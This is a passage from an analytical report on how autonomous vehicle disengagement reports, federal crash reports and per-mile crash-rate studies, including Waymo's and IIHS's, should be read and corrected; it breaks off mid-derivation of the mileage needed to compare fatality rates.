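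Those figures put a rough limit on how often agents can help. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or one agent-hour for every 340 miles driven. Waymo says a typical interaction lasts only seconds. If each one took 30 seconds and the agents never paused, they could answer at most one request every 2.8 miles. The true rate must be lower, since agents have idle time and other duties, but it could be one every 10 miles or one every 300, so the small staff doesn't prove that the cars rarely need help.

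An older account suggests that remote interventions can far outnumber reported disengagements. The letter from Senator Edward J. Markey's office to the companies cites a 2021 Reuters article in which an anonymous former Waymo remote operator recalled intervening about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported 21 disengagements in California for 2020. The letter calls the reason for the difference unclear. The operator may have been helping cars outside California, where the reporting rule did not apply, or giving help that left the ADS in charge. One person's recollection is also not enough to calculate a rate.

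A count of remote sessions would have some of the same faults as a count of takeovers. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission about cars that had stopped during a power outage, Waymo (2026) pointed out that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed the help it received. A cautious system that requests help early would also look worse than one that keeps driving. These faults are a good reason to publish the outcome of each request along with the total, but a weak reason to withhold both.

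### What the reports were still good for

Disengagement reports are most useful for comparing a company with its own past record. If the roads, the driver instructions and the reporting rules stay the same, a falling rate suggests that the software is improving, as it probably did for Cruise between 2017 and 2019. Even then, the trend mostly reflects the most common problems. If engineers halved the number of dangerous occasions in the earlier example and changed nothing else, fleet A's disengagements would fall only from 200 to about 196. Fleet B's would fall from 20 to between 15 and 16, because it has fewer precautionary takeovers to mask the change.

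Very large gaps between companies may also reflect real differences between their systems. Waymo's own figures suggest that the choice of which takeovers to report can change a rate about fiftyfold. That choice could therefore account for Zoox's threefold advantage over Waymo in 2025 and Waymo's thirtyfold advantage over Nuro. In 2018, however, Waymo drove 10,000 times as far per disengagement as Apple, and different reporting habits are unlikely to explain all of that gap. The rates could distinguish a system in early development from one nearly ready for driverless operation, but they could not rank two mature systems.

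A sudden change in a company's disengagement rate can also serve as an early warning. Nuro's miles per disengagement fell by more than two-thirds in 2025. New routes, new software or a new instruction to drivers could each explain the drop. The reports gave regulators a reason to ask about the cause, though they couldn't identify it.

California's disengagement reports also made public how far most companies had driven and that some had hardly driven at all, which the companies would otherwise have kept to themselves. Of the 66 companies with testing permits in June 2020, only 36 had reported any testing in California in 2019. Fenwick criticizes the reports but acknowledges that almost no other state required anything from companies testing in public, and that some of the voluntary safety reports read like promotional material.

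Lin and colleagues stress that operational records are still valuable for detecting incidents and for debugging and improving a system. But companies use their own detailed recordings for this, and could continue even if the state published nothing.

### The bill to include deployed vehicles

In 2024, California's legislature tried to extend disengagement reporting to commercial service. The April version of Assemblymember Matt Haney's bill, AB 3061, would have required manufacturers, starting July 31, 2025, to report collisions, traffic violations, disengagements, discrimination against disabled passengers and barriers to their access, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's analysis, *AB 3061* (2024).

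A later amended version, on the legislative tracking service LegiScan, would have covered companies with testing or deployment permits. For each disengagement, they would have had to report who or what initiated it, its coordinates to five decimal places (about a meter), and the weather, road and traffic conditions. They would also have filed quarterly summaries of mileage, immobilized vehicles and traffic citations. The DMV would have begun publishing the reports in 2028.

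The bill would have closed one of the largest gaps in the record, since Waymo was moving much of its driving from testing to deployment. It would have done less about remote assistance, because the April version still defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode.

The Senate passed AB 3061 by 31 votes to 7 on August 27, 2024, and the Assembly approved the Senate's amendments by 65 to 4 the next day, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 27. In his veto message, printed in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), he supported the bill's intent but called its timeline "infeasible" for the DMV. He added that the department had just released draft regulations addressing many of the same concerns. The final regulations also ended disengagement reporting for test vehicles.

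## Crash reports: what kinds of collision occur

Deployed AVs still have a public failure record despite the veto of AB 3061, because companies have had to report their crashes to the federal regulator since 2021. Companies also have more difficulty excluding crashes than disengagements through narrow definitions, since a collision usually leaves damage and a second party who knows about it. But crash reporting has its own rules about what to report, and researchers who overlook them can reach badly wrong conclusions.

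### Who reports a crash, and which crashes

The federal Standing General Order (SGO) covers the whole country but is more selective than California's rule for test vehicles, which covered crashes causing any damage or injury. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies only to the vehicle makers, equipment makers and fleet operators on its service list. The list had 106 companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

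A company must report a qualifying crash if the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. Without this window, a company could omit a crash because its test driver took the wheel two seconds before impact. The rule also covers attempts to switch the automation on, even if the system rejected them.

The federal definition of a crash includes collisions in which the AV made no contact. When an AV brakes hard and the two cars behind it collide, its operator has to report the crash if somebody alleges that the braking contributed. The duty to report begins when the operator receives notice, which can be a news story or an unverified complaint, so first reports may be incomplete or wrong.

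Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the narrative, a written account of what happened. An outsider may therefore be unable to tell whether a car crashed in conditions it was designed for. NHTSA also removes personal information, the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number, and the day of the month.

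### The 2025 amendment and the order's status

The third amendment took effect on June 16, 2025. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* compares the old and new rules:

| Crash | Before | Since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital transport or a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
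| Airbag deployment, no other trigger | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Tow-away only, ADS | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Tow-away only, Level 2 | Report within five days | No report |
| Other property damage, ADS | Report every crash | Report monthly if damage should exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved or if the AV struck something |

Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* criticized the removal of Level 2 tow-aways from the reporting requirements. Another change matters more for AVs. An operator no longer has to report a crash in which a driver backs into its waiting AV and does $600 of damage, but it does have to report the same damage if the AV rolls into the other car. NHTSA said it wanted to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle hit a stationary AV, because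 minor ones seldom helped its investigations.

The 2025 change makes it hard to compare crash types before and after it. Suppose a fleet has 100 crashes a year, and in 60 of them another vehicle hits the AV while it is standing still. If 30 of those 60 cause less than $1,000 of damage and meet no other reporting criterion, only 70 crashes will be reported under the new rules, 30 of them involving a stationary AV. The share of reported crashes in which the AV was stationary falls from 60% to 43%, even though the crashes themselves are the same.

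The order runs for three years from April 24, 2025, but NHTSA also needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget to collect the information. The last approval, from March 2023, was for three years. In March 2026 NHTSA asked for an extension, and by May it was asking for a reinstatement, which suggests that the approval had lapsed. It had received 14 comments, most of them supportive, and decided to keep the order in its current form. It rejected proposals to add mileage, near misses and independent verification. Data releases continued, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a November analysis, used a federal release that included crashes through August.

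NHTSA also plans to make the order a permanent regulation, and two bills in Congress would change it. The BUILD America 250 Act would direct the Department of Transportation to formalize the reporting for commercial vehicles such as trucks. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) report in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* that a House committee approved the bill 62 to 2 on May 22. The full House had not yet voted when they wrote in June, despite their headline. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, the SELF DRIVE Act would replace the order with a national repository and require companies to report their automated mileage every quarter for at least five years. The committee responsible for that bill had not reached bipartisan agreement by June.

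NHTSA uses the reports as an early warning of defects. According to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), crash reports and video led the agency to open an investigation of Avride in May 2026, after the company's cars had crashed in Texas while changing lanes or failing to respond properly to vehicles and obstacles ahead. A few similar crashes can be enough to suggest a defect. To learn what kinds of crash AVs have in general, researchers need the whole set of reports and must know what is missing from it.

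### Struck from behind

The first clear pattern came from California's reports. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) covers crashes from September 2014 to March 2017. According to Jang's summary of the results, in most of these crashes another vehicle rear-ended the AV, usually when the AV was stopped or nearly stopped.

The driver behind usually gets the blame for a rear-end crash, but the car in front may still have contributed. In the Mountain View collision that Banerjee and colleagues described, the test driver of a Waymo prototype took over and braked, and the car behind ran into it. The driver behind may have been following too closely. But if the prototype had worked out a nearby pedestrian's movements sooner, it could have slowed gradually and given that driver more warning. A table of crash types would correctly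 record this as a rear-end collision with the AV in front, but it would leave out the prototype's late decision.

Test drivers also partly account for the early pattern. Waymo's Phoenix simulations indicated that these drivers prevent many crossing and turning collisions but few rear-end ones.

### Comparing crash types without mileage

Jang compared the mix of crash types for AVs and human drivers. This comparison doesn't require mileage data, which most operators don't publish, so it can include every company that files under the SGO. However, it can't show whether AVs crash more or less often than people.

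Much of the work was in getting from filings to crashes:

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Filings in the federal ADS files | 3,773 |
| Latest version of each report | 3,336 |
| ADS engaged | 3,253 |
| On public roads, excluding parking lots | 3,031 |
| Distinct crashes, after merging reports of the same one | 2,668 |
| After exclusions based on the narratives | 2,450 |
| Crashes in 2021–2024 | 828 |
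| Driverless crashes among those | 576 or 456, depending on the definition |

Counting filings as crashes would overstate the total by 54%. Jang's analysis excluded 218 incidents based on their narratives, mostly because the ADS was not engaged at the moment of impact. A crash like the one in Mountain View would therefore appear in the federal files, under the 30-second rule, but not in Jang's analysis. This exclusion should matter little for driverless cars, which have no test driver to take over.

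The data on human drivers come from NHTSA's Crash Report Sampling System, a national sample of crashes reported to the police. When Jang did the study, these data ended in 2024, so about two-thirds of the AV crashes had no human data from the same period. The SGO data also include many bumps that nobody would report to the police. To make the two datasets comparable, Jang filtered the AV crashes in two ways. One filter kept crashes with at least a minor injury, an airbag deployment or a towed vehicle, which left 243 of the 828. The other used a language model to classify each crash, based on its narrative, by whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. The model labeled 230 crashes "yes" and 295 either "yes" or "maybe".

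Jang reported a difference only if it held under both filters, and two did. Turn-across-path crashes, in which one vehicle turns across another's path (typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic), made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless vehicles than for human drivers, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. Single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, also made up a smaller share, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share.

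A low ratio does not by itself mean that AVs are better at avoiding that type of crash. Suppose human drivers and AVs each have 10 turn-across-path crashes over the same distance, but the humans have 90 other crashes and the AVs have 190 because other drivers hit them more often. The AVs' share is then half the human share, although they are no better at avoiding turn-across-path crashes. Studies with mileage data for Waymo's fleet found lower rates of intersection and single-vehicle crashes, so being hit more often is probably not the whole explanation for the low ratios.

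The single-vehicle result is the more reliable of the two. Jang used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to assign crash types from the narratives, and its labels matched the federal form's fixed fields for 74% of the crashes that could be checked. The model correctly labeled all 59 crashes that the fields identified as single-vehicle, but it also put some other crashes in that category. Correcting for these extra crashes lowers the ratios further, to between 0.16 and 0.48.

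The fixed fields don't identify turn-across-path crashes, so Jang could not check that category directly. If the language model never put other crashes in the category, it would have to miss more than half of the real ones to account for the difference. Jang also counted every collision between motor vehicles in which either was turning left or making a U-turn, which should overstate the AVs' share. The ratio stayed below 1, at 0.57 to 0.76, in the five comparisons that used the unweighted human sample. It rose to 1.24 when Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the AVs' driving conditions. It also rose above 1 in nearly all the unweighted comparisons when crashes with unclear vehicle movements were included. The finding therefore depends partly on trusting the language model's classifications.

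### Who hits whom

Jang also used quasi-induced exposure to examine how often the AV was the striking vehicle in rear-end crashes. This method treats the vehicles that others hit as a sample of the traffic, so researchers can compare groups of vehicles without knowing how far they drive.

Suppose one car in ten in a city is red, and the city has 100 rear-end crashes between two cars. Drivers who brake too late hit cars regardless of color, so about ten of the struck cars should be red. If red cars strike the other car in only two of the crashes, their ratio of striking to being struck is 2/10, or 0.2. For all cars together the ratio must be 1, because each crash has one striking car and one struck car.

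In rear-end crashes that passed the severity filter, Jang found that driverless AVs ran into the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times that another vehicle ran into them, a ratio of 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). Other ways of filtering the crashes gave ratios between 0.077 and 0.150. Without Waymo the ratio was 0.143, but the interval was 0 to 0.45, so there is little evidence about other companies.

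The method fails if something about a group of vehicles makes others hit them more often. If the red cars tended to brake abruptly, drivers might hit 20 of them instead of 10. The ratio would fall to 0.1 even though the red cars still hit other cars only twice. For AVs, this bias would have to be very large to explain the whole result, because the corrected ratio would reach 1 only if other vehicles hit them about eight times as often as their presence in traffic would predict.

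A smaller bias is possible. Jang found that 52% of the AVs in these rear-end crashes were stationary at impact, compared with 65% of human-driven vehicles in the same position, and saw no sign of bias in this comparison. This is only weak evidence against abrupt braking, because a car that brakes suddenly may still be moving when the car behind hits it.

In other types of crash, AVs were standing still far more often than human-driven vehicles:

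| Crash type | AV stationary at impact | Human-driven vehicle stationary at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Sideswipe, same direction | 64.7% | 6.3% |
| One vehicle turns into the other's path | 41.7% | 5.4% |
| Straight paths that cross | 20.0% | 0.4% |

Some of these AVs may have stopped in time to avoid a worse collision, while others may have hesitated in the middle of an intersection. The fields Jang used don't distinguish these cases.

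### Four traps in the federal files

The federal crash report form has a field for the type of driver or operator. Waymo enters "None" for its driverless cars, but Cruise entered a remote operator. Selecting only "None" for 2021 to 2024 gives 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. Including remote operators raises the total to 576 and lowers Waymo's share to 79%. Neither choice is clearly right, because a remote operator might have been steering the car, so Jang reported both. Even in the larger group, most of the crashes are Waymo's, which limits what the study can show about driverless cars in general.

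Of the full set of 2,450 crashes, 791 led to a tow of only the AV and 159 to a tow of the other vehicle. Damage can't explain this difference if the AV is usually stationary when someone else hits it. Jang attributes it to operators recovering an AV whenever it can't resume automated driving, for instance because a knock has misaligned a sensor. If any tow counts as a sign of severity, reversing crashes appear to make up 10.3 times as large a share of severe crashes for AVs as for human drivers, and same-direction sideswipes 2.2 times as large a share. If only tows of the other vehicle count, no reversing crashes remain and the ratio for sideswipes falls to 0.34.

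Tows seem to have become a worse measure of severity. Jang's totals imply that 15% of the crashes from 2021 to 2024 passed the severity filter only because the AV was towed, compared with 34% of those from 2025 and 2026. The share with an injury or airbag deployment rose only from 12% to 13%. A change in how operators recover their cars or fill in the form is therefore a more likely cause of the increase in tows than crashes becoming much more serious.

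In 52% of driverless crashes, the AV had no passengers, so nobody on board could be injured. Among crashes that passed the severity filter, 28% of the 167 driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of human crashes. When Jang counted only AVs with passengers, the driverless injury rate rose to 44%, which closes about 42% of the gap. The comparison is still imperfect, since an AV carrying a passenger may take different routes at different times from one driving empty to a pickup.

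According to the point of contact recorded on the federal form, the AV was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes. The language model classified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of these based on the companies' narratives, even though it was instructed to judge by the point of contact and ignore fault. Jang therefore used the form's fields for the rear-end ratio. Companies fill in those fields too, but they have less room there to choose a flattering description.

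The narratives also leave out important facts. Of 512 crashes for which the form named a police agency, the model judged 240 not police-reportable, and in 237 of these the narrative did not mention the police. Missing facts also led the model to judge 18 of 241 injury crashes and 20 of 112 airbag crashes not police-reportable. The model therefore probably undercounted police-reportable crashes. Its answer also changed in about 18% of cases when Jang added or changed facts that should have made no difference.

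### Why another study found more turning crashes

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) seems to contradict Jang on turning. It compared 2,100 accidents involving vehicles with an ADS or driver assistance with 35,113 involving human-driven vehicles. According to Jang, it found accidents less likely for the automated vehicles in most matched situations, but 1.98 times as likely when turning and 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk.

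Abdel-Aty and Ding's turning category is much broader than Jang's. It includes vehicles turning right and vehicles joining another road, whereas Jang's result concerns turns across another vehicle's path, so both results can be true. Suppose that 20 of 100 human accidents involve turning, 15 of them across another vehicle's path, and that 33 of 100 AV accidents involve turning, five of them across another vehicle's path. The odds of turning are then 33/67 for the AVs and 20/80 for the humans, an odds ratio of 1.97, which is close to Abdel-Aty and Ding's result. But turns across another vehicle's path account for 5% of the AV accidents and 15% of the human ones, a ratio of one third, which is within Jang's range.

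The two studies also cover different vehicles, since Abdel-Aty and Ding included driver assistance while Jang's comparison was limited to driverless operation. Abdel-Aty and Ding's odds ratio of 1.98 does not show that a turn by an automated vehicle is twice as dangerous, because both of the groups they compared consist only of accidents. If the automated vehicles made more turns, they could have had more turning accidents without being worse at turning. The same limitation applies to the result for driving at dawn and dusk.

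### When driver-assistance crashes get mixed in

The most serious misreading of the files is to count Level 2 crashes as AV crashes. A 2025 paper reports 112 fatal crashes involving vehicles at Level 3 and above. That figure is hard to reconcile with Jang's data, which cover every ADS operator filing under the SGO from 2021 to August 2026 and contain only 241 crashes with a recorded injury, minor to fatal. Nearly half of those crashes would have to have been fatal. Unless the paper used crashes from outside the federal files, it very probably counted Level 2 crashes.

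NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies filing under earlier versions of the order sometimes classified Level 2 driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems (ADS), and vice versa. NHTSA used to sort the crashes in its charts by whether the vehicle was equipped with an ADS, but it now sorts them by which system was engaged.

Mixing Level 2 crashes with AV crashes distorts the number of deaths more than the total number of crashes. Companies have to report a Level 2 crash only if it involves a death, a trip to the hospital, an airbag deployment or a vulnerable road user, so the Level 2 file consists of relatively serious crashes. It is also likely to be large, since NHTSA expects about 3,700 such reports a year. A few hundred Level 2 records misfiled as AV crashes could raise the number of AV crashes modestly but multiply the number of deaths.

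The Level 2 counts may also miss crashes, because most of these cars belong to private owners and the manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the car transmits data or the owner complains. A company whose cars send detailed data after every crash will report more of its crashes than one that waits for customers to call. AV operators monitor their fleets much more closely, so their reports should be more complete. Those reports still lack mileage, though NHTSA can ask for it during an investigation.

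## Crash rates per mile compared with human drivers

Published estimates of autonomous vehicles' crash rate per mile range from a third of the human rate to thousands of times the human rate. Much of that range comes from how each study calculated its rates and what it counted as a crash.

### The claim that AVs crashed 15 to 4,000 times as often

Banerjee and colleagues concluded that human drivers were 15 to 4,000 times less likely to have an accident over the same distance than the AVs of companies that had reported accidents. There were 42 accidents in their data: 25 from Waymo, 14 from GM Cruise and one each from Delphi, Nissan and Uber. The DMV had blacked out details that identified some of the cars, so the researchers could not calculate an accident rate for each car directly. They used a detour through disengagements:

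accidents per mile = (disengagements per mile) / (disengagements per accident)

For Waymo this gives 0.000745 / 18, or about 41 accidents per million miles. The researchers put the human rate at 2 per million, which makes Waymo's rate 20.7 times as high.

The "15" is Nissan's ratio, and it has a misplaced decimal point. The paper gives Nissan's rate as 3.057 × 10<sup>−4</sup> accidents per mile. Dividing that by the human rate of 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> gives 153, but the paper prints 15.285. After this correction, the lowest ratio is Waymo's 21.

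The detour itself causes a larger error. If both terms in the formula came from a company's totals, the disengagements would cancel out and leave accidents divided by miles. But the researchers used the median disengagement rate across a company's cars for the first term, so nothing cancels. GM Cruise's median was about six times its overall rate, and its accident rate came out about six times too high. Dividing accidents by miles avoids the problem:

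| Manufacturer | Accidents | Miles | Accidents per million miles | Ratio to human rate | Ratio in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 25 | 1,060,200 | 23.6 | 12 | 20.7 |
| Delphi | 1 | 19,751 | 50.6 | 25 | 23.0 |
| Nissan | 1 | 5,584 | 179 | 90 | 15.3 |
| GM Cruise | 14 | 10,015 | 1,398 | 699 | 4,421.5 |

The range is then 12 to 700. Delphi and Nissan each had only one accident, so their ratios are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Delphi's ratio runs from 0.6 to about 140.

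### Counting the same kind of crash

The corrected ratios still compare different events. The human rate of one accident every 500,000 miles counts only crashes reported to the police, while the AV rates also include minor bumps. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites a federal estimate that more than half of US crashes in 2019, and about a third of those with injuries, were not reported to the police.

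The comparison also mixes units. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash in 100 miles. An AV fleet's rate counts the fleet's own vehicles in crashes, so the matching human figure is crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. Waymo, which explains this point on its safety data website, gives national figures for 2022 of 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The 2 per million that Banerjee and colleagues used is evidently a rate of crashes. With about 1.8 vehicles per crash, the matching figure would be around 3.6.

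The table below applies these corrections to Waymo's early record one at a time. The last two rows use figures from Teoh and colleagues. They found that human drivers in four urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crash involvements per million miles, excluding freeways, and they judged 22% of reported AV crashes serious enough for a police report.

| Correction | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio |
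|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 41.4 | 2.0 | 20.7 |
| Accidents divided by miles | 23.6 | 2.0 | 12 |
| Human drivers counted by vehicle | 23.6 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| Urban streets only | 23.6 | 4.06 | 5.8 |
| Police-reportable crashes only | 5.2 | 4.06 | 1.3 |

The last row is an illustration, not an estimate, because the 22% comes from crashes between 2021 and 2024. The row also represents only five or six crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about half to three times the human rate. Still, applying the 22% reduces the ratio from 21 to a level that chance could explain.

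Other evidence from the same years is also consistent with a crash rate near or below that of human drivers. According to Teoh and colleagues, a 2017 study by Teoh and Kidd assessed the Google program's crashes from their narratives and found a rate 64% lower than human drivers'. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) counts 63 Waymo crashes in 4.12 million test miles from 2015 to 2019, or 15 per million miles. If 22% of those were police-reportable, the rate would be 3.4 per million miles. All of these cars had test drivers, so the figures reflect the combined performance of the software and the driver.

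### The Insurance Institute's study of driverless cars

A July 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues is the most detailed comparison of driverless cars with human drivers by researchers outside the autonomous vehicle industry. The team works at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund.

The analysis began with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. Merging duplicates and updates left 977 incidents. The analysis excluded 239 that happened off public roads, occurred while a person was driving the AV, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. It also excluded two whose narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736 crashes.

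The three researchers judged from each narrative whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They counted every airbag deployment as reportable. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, they generally did not count the crash. At least two of the three had to agree on each case, and they settled the rest by discussion. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577. They treated every "maybe" as a "yes", which raises the AVs' rate.

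Of the resulting 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, 64 of them in driverless operation. Waymo reported 49.96 million driverless miles for the period, so its driverless crash rate was 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, again without freeways, a rate of 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

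The results varied by city. The last column, which is not from the study, gives a 95% confidence interval for each ratio, based on chance variation in Waymo's crash counts.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | Range of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 0.16 to 0.34 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 0.42 to 0.96 |
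| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 0.11 to 0.63 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 0.13 to 3.7 |

Two crashes in Austin are too few to show whether Waymo did better or worse there than human drivers. Waymo probably did better than human drivers in San Francisco, but the difference could be small.

Pooling the cities made little difference to the overall result, even though Waymo drove 32% of its miles in the San Francisco area, compared with 12% for human drivers. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage gives a human rate of 3.84 and a reduction of 67%. Matching by year as well as city gives a reduction of 69%.

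### How far the result depends on judgment

How the crash narratives are coded matters much more. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the final sample, or 7.4 per million miles. Waymo's rate would be 83% higher than the human rate, instead of 68% lower, if all of these crashes counted, and 88% lower if only the 25 definite cases did.

Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate if about 203 of the 372 crashes were police-reportable. The researchers counted 64 as reportable, so they would have to have wrongly rejected 139. Their own check suggests this is unlikely. Across all companies, the federal records mention police involvement, such as an investigating agency, in 16% of the crashes the researchers coded as not reportable. If that share holds for Waymo's driverless cars, about 49 of the rejected crashes involved the police. Counting all 49 as reportable would still leave Waymo's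 rate 44% below the human rate.

IIHS did the coding and compiled the human data independently, but its only measure of how far Waymo's cars had driven came from Waymo. Only a huge error in that mileage would erase the difference, since 64 crashes would match the human rate only if the cars had driven 16 million miles instead of 50 million.

The mileage figures for human drivers also have problems. Between 2023 and 2024, official human mileage fell by 18% in Phoenix and rose by 29% in the San Francisco area. Teoh and colleagues suspected a data error or a change in state reporting, but found that the problem did not alter their conclusions.

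Waymo also probably did more of its driving on slow streets than human drivers did, and a given mistake does less damage there. Nearly half of its police-reportable crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes (the limit was unknown for another 24%). On the other hand, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests it drove more at night. Without mileage by speed limit and time of day, nobody can work out how much either difference affects the comparison.

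### Injuries and empty cars

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The figure is based on 14 Waymo crashes, and the confidence interval for the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate runs from 0.11 to 0.32. Another seven Waymo crashes had injuries of unknown severity. Counting crashes of unknown severity as injury crashes, for both Waymo and human drivers, changes the reduction to 75%.

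Empty cars explain part of this advantage, but far from all of it. The Waymo vehicle was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, and 25 of those 31 caused only property damage. Of the 33 crashes with somebody on board, 18 caused only property damage. If the empty cars had produced injuries as often as the occupied ones, there would have been about 29 known and possible injury crashes instead of 21, and the reduction would still have been about 66%.

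A city that wants to know how many people get hurt per mile should leave this effect in the comparison, because an absent driver can't be injured, but a passenger deciding whether to ride should remove it.

The effect on a city's crashes also depends on how much driving robotaxis add and which trips they replace. If a robotaxi crashes 82% less often per mile than a human driver and replaces a trip by one, it could drive more than five times the distance before it caused more crashes than the driver would have. But if it replaces a train ride, or a trip nobody would have made, almost any crash it has is an extra one. Waymo argues that robotaxis would have to increase total mileage by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, which it considers unrealistic, but this threshold is wrong because the break-even point depends on which trips people give up. Waymo's crash data don't cover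 that.

### Waymo's own comparisons

*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, compared the company's driverless cars with human drivers, using 7.14 million Waymo miles through October 2023. It reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo, based on only about three crashes, and 2.80 for human drivers. A second Waymo study covered 56.7 million miles and, as Jang notes, found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

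The latest figures on the company's website cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The number of crashes below is calculated from the published reductions.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
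| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

IIHS removed minor AV crashes from the count. Waymo instead compares only outcomes that are harder to overlook and, for injuries, also raises the human count. It assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, so if the police record 100, it estimates the total as 100/0.68, or 147. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%, compared with 82% with it.

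The company also adjusts the human rate for where its cars drive. If people have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and Waymo drives three-quarters of its miles downtown, the human benchmark is five. In San Francisco such adjustments have a large effect:

| Area | Human injury crashes per million miles, Teoh and colleagues | The same, corrected for underreporting | Waymo's benchmark |
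|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, underreporting accounts for nearly the whole difference between the two sources. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times that of Teoh and colleagues after the correction for underreporting. Teoh and colleagues used the wider urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city during their study. Waymo's choice is reasonable because dense streets have more crashes per mile, but against the wider area's corrected rate, the company's reduction in San Francisco would be 64% instead of 90%.

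The airbag result avoids some of these difficulties, though the location adjustment still applies. Airbags in a Waymo vehicle deploy whether or not anybody is inside, so empty cars don't affect the count. Waymo doesn't correct this result for underreporting. Some human crashes with airbag deployments probably go unreported, in which case the true reduction is larger than 82%.

A remaining objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that the comparison is meant to measure the change from driving as it is now, and that nobody records how many miles impaired drivers cover. Both points are fair, but a comparison with all drivers does not show whether Waymo's cars crash less often than an attentive, sober person. IIHS researchers also caution that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not by itself make a deployment "safe".

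### Insurance claims

Insurance records allow a comparison that doesn't depend on police reports or on anyone's reading of a narrative. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared third-party liability claims against Waymo's cars with claims against human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarizes the results for 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars drew nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, 88% and 92% fewer than for the general driving population. Compared with drivers of recent models, which tend to have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

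The 92% is based on only two injury claims, and chance variation in that count alone gives a range from about 71% to 99%. Claims also measure something narrower than crashes. When a driver runs into the back of a stopped Waymo car, the claim normally goes to that driver's insurer, so a fleet that other vehicles often hit could have a better claims record than crash record. This may partly explain why the claims study found larger reductions than the 68% for police-reportable crashes.

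The claims study shares authors and mileage with Waymo's other work, so it is not fully independent. But it uses a different record of harm, and claims have different weaknesses from police data, so a single reporting problem is unlikely to explain all of the results.

### How many miles a comparison of deaths needs

Schwall and colleagues pointed out that comparing two groups takes more miles when the outcome is rarer or the difference between the groups is smaller. Deaths are by far the hardest outcome to compare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far AVs would have to drive to demonstrate a fatality rate below that of human drivers.

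Suppose AVs have the same fatality rate as people, *h* deaths per mile. If deaths occur independently, the probability of none in *n* miles is

*e*<sup>−*hn*</sup>

To reject the assumption with 95% confidence, this probability has to be 5% or less, which requires

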